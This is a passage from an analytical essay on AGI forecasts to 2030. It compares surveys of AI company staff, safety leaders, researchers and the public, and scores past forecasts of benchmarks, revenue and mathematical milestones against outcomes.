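| Average share of one's own working hours that AI could take over by 2030 | 75% | 28% (workers) |
| AI could do at least 80% of one's own work by 2030 | Over 50% | 5% (workers) |

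A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in chemistry and still be unable to run an office, so such a discovery does not amount to AGI. The question closest to AGI that staff answered was about AI's share of the work needed to make a frontier model. The median employee thought the share was already 51%, and expected it to reach 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030.

Like the figures in the Cybernews poll, the 91% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", then 91% of staff put the probability between 50% and 100%, and the rest put it between 0% and 50%. Their average could be anything from 46% to 96%. The same reasoning puts the public's average between 20% and 70%. Because the ranges overlap, these figures alone don't prove that the average employee is more confident than the average American, but the other answers make it very likely.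 Between 19% and 40% of the public, depending on the task, thought AI would never manage some of the things on the list, compared with at most 2% of staff.

Public opinion may be moving as well. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September, the Nobel share was 44%.

### Leaders in AI safety

In February 2026, 59 people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on catastrophic risk, let the organisers publish their answers on AGI. The survey defined AGI as a system that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers adopted it. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Among the 48 who answered an optional question, the median was a 25% chance by 2030. Thirteen of the 59 gave at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, and 43 did so for 2035.

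The definition covers physical jobs, and several respondents said this made their answers later, one of them by one to three years. Moving everyone's answer earlier by that amount would put the median for office work between 2030 and 2032.

These people agree with each other far more than AI researchers do. The middle half of their 50% dates runs from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half in the merged answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. Part of the difference comes from the 90% threshold, because respondents don't have to consider the last and hardest occupation. But the two surveys also reached very different people, and no one has asked both groups both questions.

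### The sceptics

In a 2025 survey by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up present methods was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question did not mention a date, so someone can agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon, though sceptics often cite the figure as evidence against early dates. Hassabis holds both views. In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, he says that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations, such as continuous learning and better memory. He also disagrees there with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who regards large language models as a dead end.

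The effect of the AAAI answer on a forecast for 2030 depends on how soon someone finds what is missing. Suppose scaling has a 20% chance of being enough, and that if it is enough, the probability of AGI by 2030 is 60%. If a breakthrough is needed and has a 10% chance of coming in time, the overall probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%. If the chance of a timely breakthrough is 50% instead, the overall probability is 52%, even though the estimate for scaling hasn't changed.

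Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, wrote in June 2026 that "we won't see AGI this decade" and that we are not even close. Like Hassabis at Davos, he argues that solving an equation is easier than coming up with the conjecture that opens a field, and that playing in an established style is easier than inventing a new one. They both also argue that an AI fully equal to humans would need physical skill, where robots are far behind.

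This argument assumes a demanding definition of AGI, so it has little bearing on LEAP's, which requires AI to match 90th-percentile professionals, not Einstein, and excludes physical abilities. It also relies on an assessment of AI from January 2026, and Hassabis had cut his own estimate by more than half before the end of October. Marcus gives no probability either, so his estimate could be 10% or 1%.

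Sceptics who give numbers can be very confident. Yarrow Bouchard put LEAP's slow scenario at "well under one in a thousand", which implies an even lower probability for AGI. In one online debate about AGI dates, a critic put AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, arguing that the influential models mostly restate their makers' intuitions. That may be a good reason to ignore the models, but it doesn't justify 99.99% confidence that AGI won't arrive by then, which requires near-certainty that nobody will make the necessary advances within nine years.

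### People who changed their minds

A survey's median can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose five respondents expect AGI in 2029, 2031, 2034, 2040 and 2050, so the median is 2034. If the last two don't reply to the next round and two newcomers answer 2030 and 2032, the median becomes 2031. Even if the three who stayed had each moved their forecast a year later, the median would still be earlier than before, at 2032. AI Impacts invites a new set of researchers each round, so different respondents could explain part of the change between its rounds.

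Following named people avoids the problem. A comparison from April 2026 tracked forecasters who had published at least two dated AGI forecasts with some indication of their uncertainty. Most moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, with exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

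The comparison is rough. The people in it define AGI differently, and some have changed their definitions. The compiler had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges and rounded every forecast to one of four dates. The comparison also covers only people who like to publish forecasts. Still, Hassabis's statements follow the same path through 2025 and 2026, and the AI Futures Project's later updates continue it.

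Forecasters who use their evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next, because if they could, they should change them now. A run of changes in one direction therefore suggests that people were slow to react. These forecasts moved forward, back and forward again, which is closer to what honest reactions to mixed news would produce. But forecasters read the same charts and each other's posts, so a dozen people changing their forecasts in the same quarter shouldn't count as a dozen separate pieces of evidence.

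### Access to unreleased models

The simplest explanation for why AI company staff expect AGI early is that they have seen something outsiders haven't. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report based on Business Insider's reporting, lists regular use of unreleased models and larger AI budgets among the likely causes of the gap in the Anthropic polls.

The polls don't fit this explanation well. If better access were the main cause, staff and the public should disagree about what AI can do today, but they nearly agree about the hardest tasks and disagree instead about how fast AI will progress. Staff may have answered the question about today with released models in mind, which would hide some of their disagreement with the public about current AI.

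Regular users of AI are closer to the staff view, but still far from it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% thought that by 2030 it would manage at least seven of the eight tasks on the list, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. The average worker said AI could do 28% of their own work. The figure was 33% among people in computing, engineering and science, 40% among regular users in those fields, and 75% among Anthropic's staff. Occupation and use together account for 12 points of the 47-point gap between the average worker and Anthropic's staff, or about a quarter.

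Outsiders' responses to internal data are better evidence that access affects forecasts. METR's staff saw Anthropic's internal data and judged that progress had roughly doubled in speed, and forecasters who work for no AI company then moved their dates earlier. The internal data mattered in that case, but it still leaves room for disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

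### Money and reputation

Anthropic sells Claude, and the value of AI companies depends heavily on what people expect AI to do next, as TecnoAndroid points out. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The more sceptical ones said that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors.

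According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That is a reason to discount some of the urgency, but it's unclear whether this motive also affected the dates he predicts.

A steady commercial interest can explain why company leaders give early dates, but not why those dates change. Google had as much to gain from excitement about AI in January 2026 as it did a year earlier, yet Hassabis had moved his date more than four years later. Early dates also come from people without a product to sell, since many of the safety leaders at the February summit work for nonprofits.

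Concern for their reputations may also affect what academics say about AGI. One interviewee told Field and colleagues that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Another said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics who discussed such things might lose funding. If so, some academics who expect AGI soon keep quiet about it, and surveys that promise anonymity should find earlier dates than public debate suggests.

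### Who joins which field

People who think AGI is close are more likely to take a job building it or to spend their careers making it safe. Interviewees at the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave universities to work there. Staff would then already expect AGI soon when they start, regardless of what they see on the job.

Anthropic polled the American public and its own staff, then fed five of each respondent's answers, including ones about future abilities, adoption and time saved, into an economic model. The median American's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median employee's implied 17.1%, compared with actual growth of 2.2% last year. Another 23,075 people chose to fill in the questionnaire on the Anthropic Institute's website, and their answers implied 12.5%. These visitors had no access to unreleased models and most presumably had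 no Anthropic salary, yet their figure was about 60% of the way from the public's to the staff's. Interest in the subject alone seems to explain much of the gap. That doesn't mean the visitors are wrong, because people who follow a subject may know more about it.

The February summit drew the same objection. Critics said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, given them memos by the most prominent people who held those views, and left out opponents. An organiser replied that many attendees probably answered before reading the memos and had thought about the questions long before. This addresses the concern about the memos but not the one about who attended, because someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to become a leader in AI safety.

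### Whether AI will speed up AI research

Field and colleagues found that researchers' views on how AI research will become automated differed clearly by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path of small improvements, starting from coding. One proposed to "put it on a calendar" by counting how many times the length of task AI can handle must double to reach 40 hours. University researchers more often saw major obstacles that would need new ideas. Field and colleagues also cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns.

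Only two of the 25 people interviewed clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Interviewees disagreed over what would hold it back. Computing power came up in 11 interviews and data in five. In 15, people distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One PhD student said this was because nobody can tell that an idea will change a field until it has, so there is little to train a model on.

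Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on how much research people expect AI to do. Someone who expects AI to do most research by 2028 can accept that two breakthroughs are missing and still expect AGI by 2030, because AI would help find them. Someone who doesn't expect this would assume that each breakthrough will take as long as breakthroughs usually do.

The interviews can't show how common each view is, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Seven of them worked at leading AI companies and nine at universities. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, an Anthropic model, sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. METR's later estimate supports the company researchers on well-specified work but mostly doesn't address the PhD student's point about ideas.

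Expectations outside the United States are less certain. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there generally doubt there will be an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies mainly want to use AI to make money. Yet in the AI Impacts surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than North Americans did. Both can be true, because a person may expect capable machines soon without expecting them to improve themselves explosively.

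### Whether test scores carry over to untidy work

Hassabis calls present systems "jagged intelligences" because they can answer a question brilliantly when it is phrased one way and make elementary mistakes when it is phrased another way. Optimists expect these gaps to close as models improve. Sceptics think the gaps show that something is missing, and that a high score on a well-defined test is weak evidence that a model could do a month of work in which the goal keeps changing.

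In a 2025 study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' answers disappeared when both groups assumed that AI could outdo people on month-long, open-ended projects. This is the best evidence that differing expectations about that ability are a real source of disagreement. The study had only 18 participants, who forecast an acceleration of AI progress rather than AGI, but it separates the causes of disagreement more clearly than the surveys do.

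Anthropic's staff think they have seen the skills carry over. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 59% of them said AI cut the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may foreshadow what happens elsewhere. But most employers, such as banks and hospitals, aren't young software companies organised around their own AI, so they may not get the same results a year and a half later.

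Staff also don't seem to expect the remaining work to disappear soon. According to NDTV, 95% of them thought Anthropic would employ more people within a year. Legg similarly distinguished between reaching AGI and using it. In 2024, he already gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, but he said putting it to practical use was "decades away" because AI would first have to become cheaper and robots would have to mature.

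## How earlier forecasts have fared

The groups that disagree about 2030 have also forecast test scores, company revenue, mathematical results and economic statistics, and many of those outcomes are now known. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters have been among those who underestimated it most, despite their strong records on other subjects.

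### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

At the start of 2025, a survey by the website AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during the year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score is

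(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26.

The score of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to all three questions. Most of the total penalty came from the 30% forecast, whose penalty of 0.49 is larger than the other two combined. Three questions are too few to judge any forecaster. If the three probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been 0.23, so 0.26 could easily be bad luck.

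A good score requires both calibration and what *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) calls resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. (This is unrelated to a question's resolution, the rule that settles it.) If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution.

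A critic once described Metaculus's record on yes-or-no AI questions as "near chance". Metaculus replied that this depended on using a small subset of the questions or on treating a Brier score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only ever said 29% or 71% would score about 0.207. That is better than guessing, but such a forecaster can't usually tell what will happen. Across all its AI questions, Metaculus found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

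### The 2022 tournament

Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 38 have settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters with the experts on each subject. Both groups were surprised by the results on AI. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual result.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
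|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 9.7% probability happens now and then, so one such result would mean little. Four look much worse for the forecasters, but how much worse depends on whether the events were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' imply about 1 in 500, so the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from language models that were getting better at many things at once. If a single cause produced all of them, they count as one surprise, and the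 evidence favours the experts by only 8.6 to 2.3, or about 3.7 to 1. The correct ratio is probably closer to 3.7 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

On the tournament's climate questions, by contrast, both the superforecasters and the climate experts expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

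In both subjects, the specialists expected more from their technology than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI experts' better record on AI is therefore weak evidence that they are better forecasters, since they may simply have been optimistic about a field in which optimism turned out to be right.

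Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

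### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

AI Digest's survey attracted 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so they were far more confident of rapid progress than most researchers. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate on tests and much less so on AI's effects in the world:

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
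|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

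Staff of the AI Futures Project did well in the same exercise. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their worst results relative to other participants came from expecting too much progress on RE-Bench and SWE-bench.

LEAP's panel, which includes many people who don't expect AGI soon, predicted slower AI progress than occurred on most of the questions that can already be checked. Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. Todd reports that it scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 23% by the end of 2026. That was also well above the panel's average, but AI reached 53% a year before that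 date.

In spring 2026, the LEAP survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed, Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

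An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. By 2026 the doubling time was closer to four months. The median expert was in effect forecasting from an out-of-date trend, though the panelists may not have calculated it this way.

The panel also underestimated how much people would use and pay for AI. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual share was 5.7%.

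### Mathematics

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored AI researchers' forecasts for 32 specific milestones in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and judged them "just right" overall. Forecasts in the 2022 survey were less accurate. Respondents expected AI to take years to write a passable high-school history essay, but ChatGPT could do it within months.

One forecast from December 2024 was much further off. Todd reports that the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) recounts that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier-Stokes problem on the equations for fluid flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another, the Riemann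 hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and two independent groups had confirmed it by the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). By then, AI had helped solve hundreds of other long-standing problems.

The researchers' median forecast was that the event would take 29 years, until 2054, but it took 21 months. If the chance is the same in every year, their forecast implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new.

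A few people did forecast this kind of progress. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030. Mathematicians took this as a joke because it rested on two data points, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) now calls it conservative. Szegedy's method was still poor. With thousands of people making predictions about AI, some will be right by luck, and looking only at the successful predictions makes weak methods look good.

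### Who came closest

In Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did, and the public underestimated it about as much as superforecasters. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

Todd scored his own forecasts along with other people's, and he chose which ones to discuss. His article defends an essay of his that critics had accused of repeating company hype, so he had a reason to find that most people had been too cautious. But he also reports his own errors, including the 7% for a mathematical breakthrough and a forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most of his comparisons use other people's published numbers, so readers can check them.

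The "AI 2027" scenario comes out well in this comparison. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues, who were also assessing their own forecast, estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, something the scenario places in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen between about spring 2028 and early 2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

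Other records of company leaders' claims look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Five had settled by September, including three by company leaders, and all three of those failed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The researcher Geoffrey Hinton was also wrong in 2016 when he said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

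The two assessments are compatible. The Ledger counts a claim that comes true six months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd asks how late it was. The Ledger also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely to be exaggerated. But delays matter a great deal for whether AGI arrives by 2030. If leaders' predictions take one to three times as long as stated to come true, Demis Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years means AGI would arrive between October 2028 and October 2035.

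Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This supports the view that AI's abilities will take a long time to change the economy. But this was an easier forecast to make, because GDP and employment usually change slowly, and in the XPT a rule that assumed no change did as well as individual forecasters.

### Whether slow forecasts of tests mean slow forecasts of AGI

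One argument for raising the 2030 figures is that the groups giving low probabilities for 2030 have also predicted that measurable abilities would arrive later than they did. If the same habits of thought produced both sets of forecasts, their AGI dates are probably too late as well.

Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests what those habits might be. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Forecasters could easily make the same mistakes about AGI as about FrontierMath.

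Revenue strengthens the case because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores. Even AI Digest's respondents, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, forecast only about half of actual 2025 revenue.

The most serious objection is that tests differ from jobs. AI had passed the human-expert level on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI notes that the test's problems are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. Epoch AI cites podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI models are becoming impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI soon, but useful at the slower rate predicted by those who expect it later.

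In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would do that year, giving half of them about an 80% chance and the other half, which were harder, about a 20% chance. Cotra scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had solved the hardest problem at the Mathematical Olympiad and finished a *Pokémon* game, both 80% predictions. It had also, at least in spirit, produced research worthy of a top mathematics journal, a 20% prediction.

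AI did less well on logistics. It was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party for twenty guests, which Cotra had rated 80% likely, and far from clear that it could plan a wedding for a hundred. Overall, milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Cotra still did not automatically raise the probabilities of the most extreme milestones, partly because the ten tasks had been easy to specify, which also makes tasks easier for AI.

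The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has produced the same disagreement. Yudkowsky regards it as the result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes that possibility seriously, but suggests that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. An AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but not work as an event planner would fail LEAP's definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

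Forecasters who agree about test scores can still disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, partly because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to it. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk by 2100, so the short-range results can't show whose long-range views deserve more trust.

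The distance to 2030 is itself a problem for forecasters. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The end of 2030 is nearly 1,500 days away, and the study doesn't show whether superforecasters' advantage lasts that long.

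Checking forecasts early also creates a bias, because milestones that arrive sooner than expected are settled first. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of twenty milestones a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a median date in the 2040s, two will arrive by 2026 on average. A check that year would then find two milestones that came decades before their median dates and none that came late, because the late ones would still be open. AI Impacts asks about dozens of milestones, so its respondents were likely to look badly wrong about at least one. Forecasts of test scores at a fixed date don't have this bias, since they can be too low as easily as too high. The XPT's were still far too low, but AI Digest's were about right.

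Forecasts of general AI can also be too early. Metaculus's median date for a weakly general system was once January 2026, but that month passed without one.

### How large a correction

Giving more weight to whichever group did better has little effect when every group's number was low. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and its AI experts gave 9%. Weighting the two groups equally gives 5%. If results on the settled AI questions favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, the estimate rises to about 7%. At 65 to 1 it rises to about 9%, and stronger evidence could not raise it above the experts' own forecast.

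The correction is larger if we assume that forecasters who expect milestones too late are off by the same factor on all of them. If milestones arrive 1.5 times as fast as a group expects, the group's probability for a date four years away should be the one it gave for six years away. Cotra's results suggest a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and LEAP's forecast of the time horizon suggests nearly 2 for its panel. The table applies these factors to two estimates for the end of 2030. The first is from LEAP's median expert in spring 2026, using the lognormal curve through the 25% and 50% dates. The second is from AI Impacts' December 2024 answers, using the compressed curve and adjusted for HLMI not having arrived by the end of 2026.

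| Estimate for the end of 2030 | Uncorrected | 1.3 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, AGI | 3% | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | 14% | 17% | 19% | 25% |

The probabilities in the right-hand column are about as high as the settled forecasts can justify. They assume that a panel that underestimated the speed of progress on software tasks underestimates it just as much for every office job (and, for HLMI, every physical task). The birthday party and wedding examples suggest otherwise. About 5–7% for LEAP and 17–19% for AI Impacts is easier to defend.

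Forecasts from late 2026 need little or no correction for earlier underestimates of progress, because the people who made them had already seen the surprises. Raising Metaculus's 51% for the second half of the year because forecasters in 2022 or 2024 were too slow, for example, would count the same evidence twice. The AI Futures Project's November forecast may need a small correction in the other direction. If progress again runs at 70–90% of the pace the group expects, an event it forecasts for the end of 2027 would happen between February and June 2028. That delay would matter for its 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 but hardly at all for 2030.

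The correction therefore narrows the gap between the forecasts but doesn't come close to closing it. For LEAP's curve to reach Metaculus's 51% by the end of 2030, AI would have to progress about seven times as fast as the median expert expects. The milestone of solving a Millennium problem came about 17 times as fast as the researchers' median date implied, but it was one of dozens of milestones, and in mathematics a computer can check every step.
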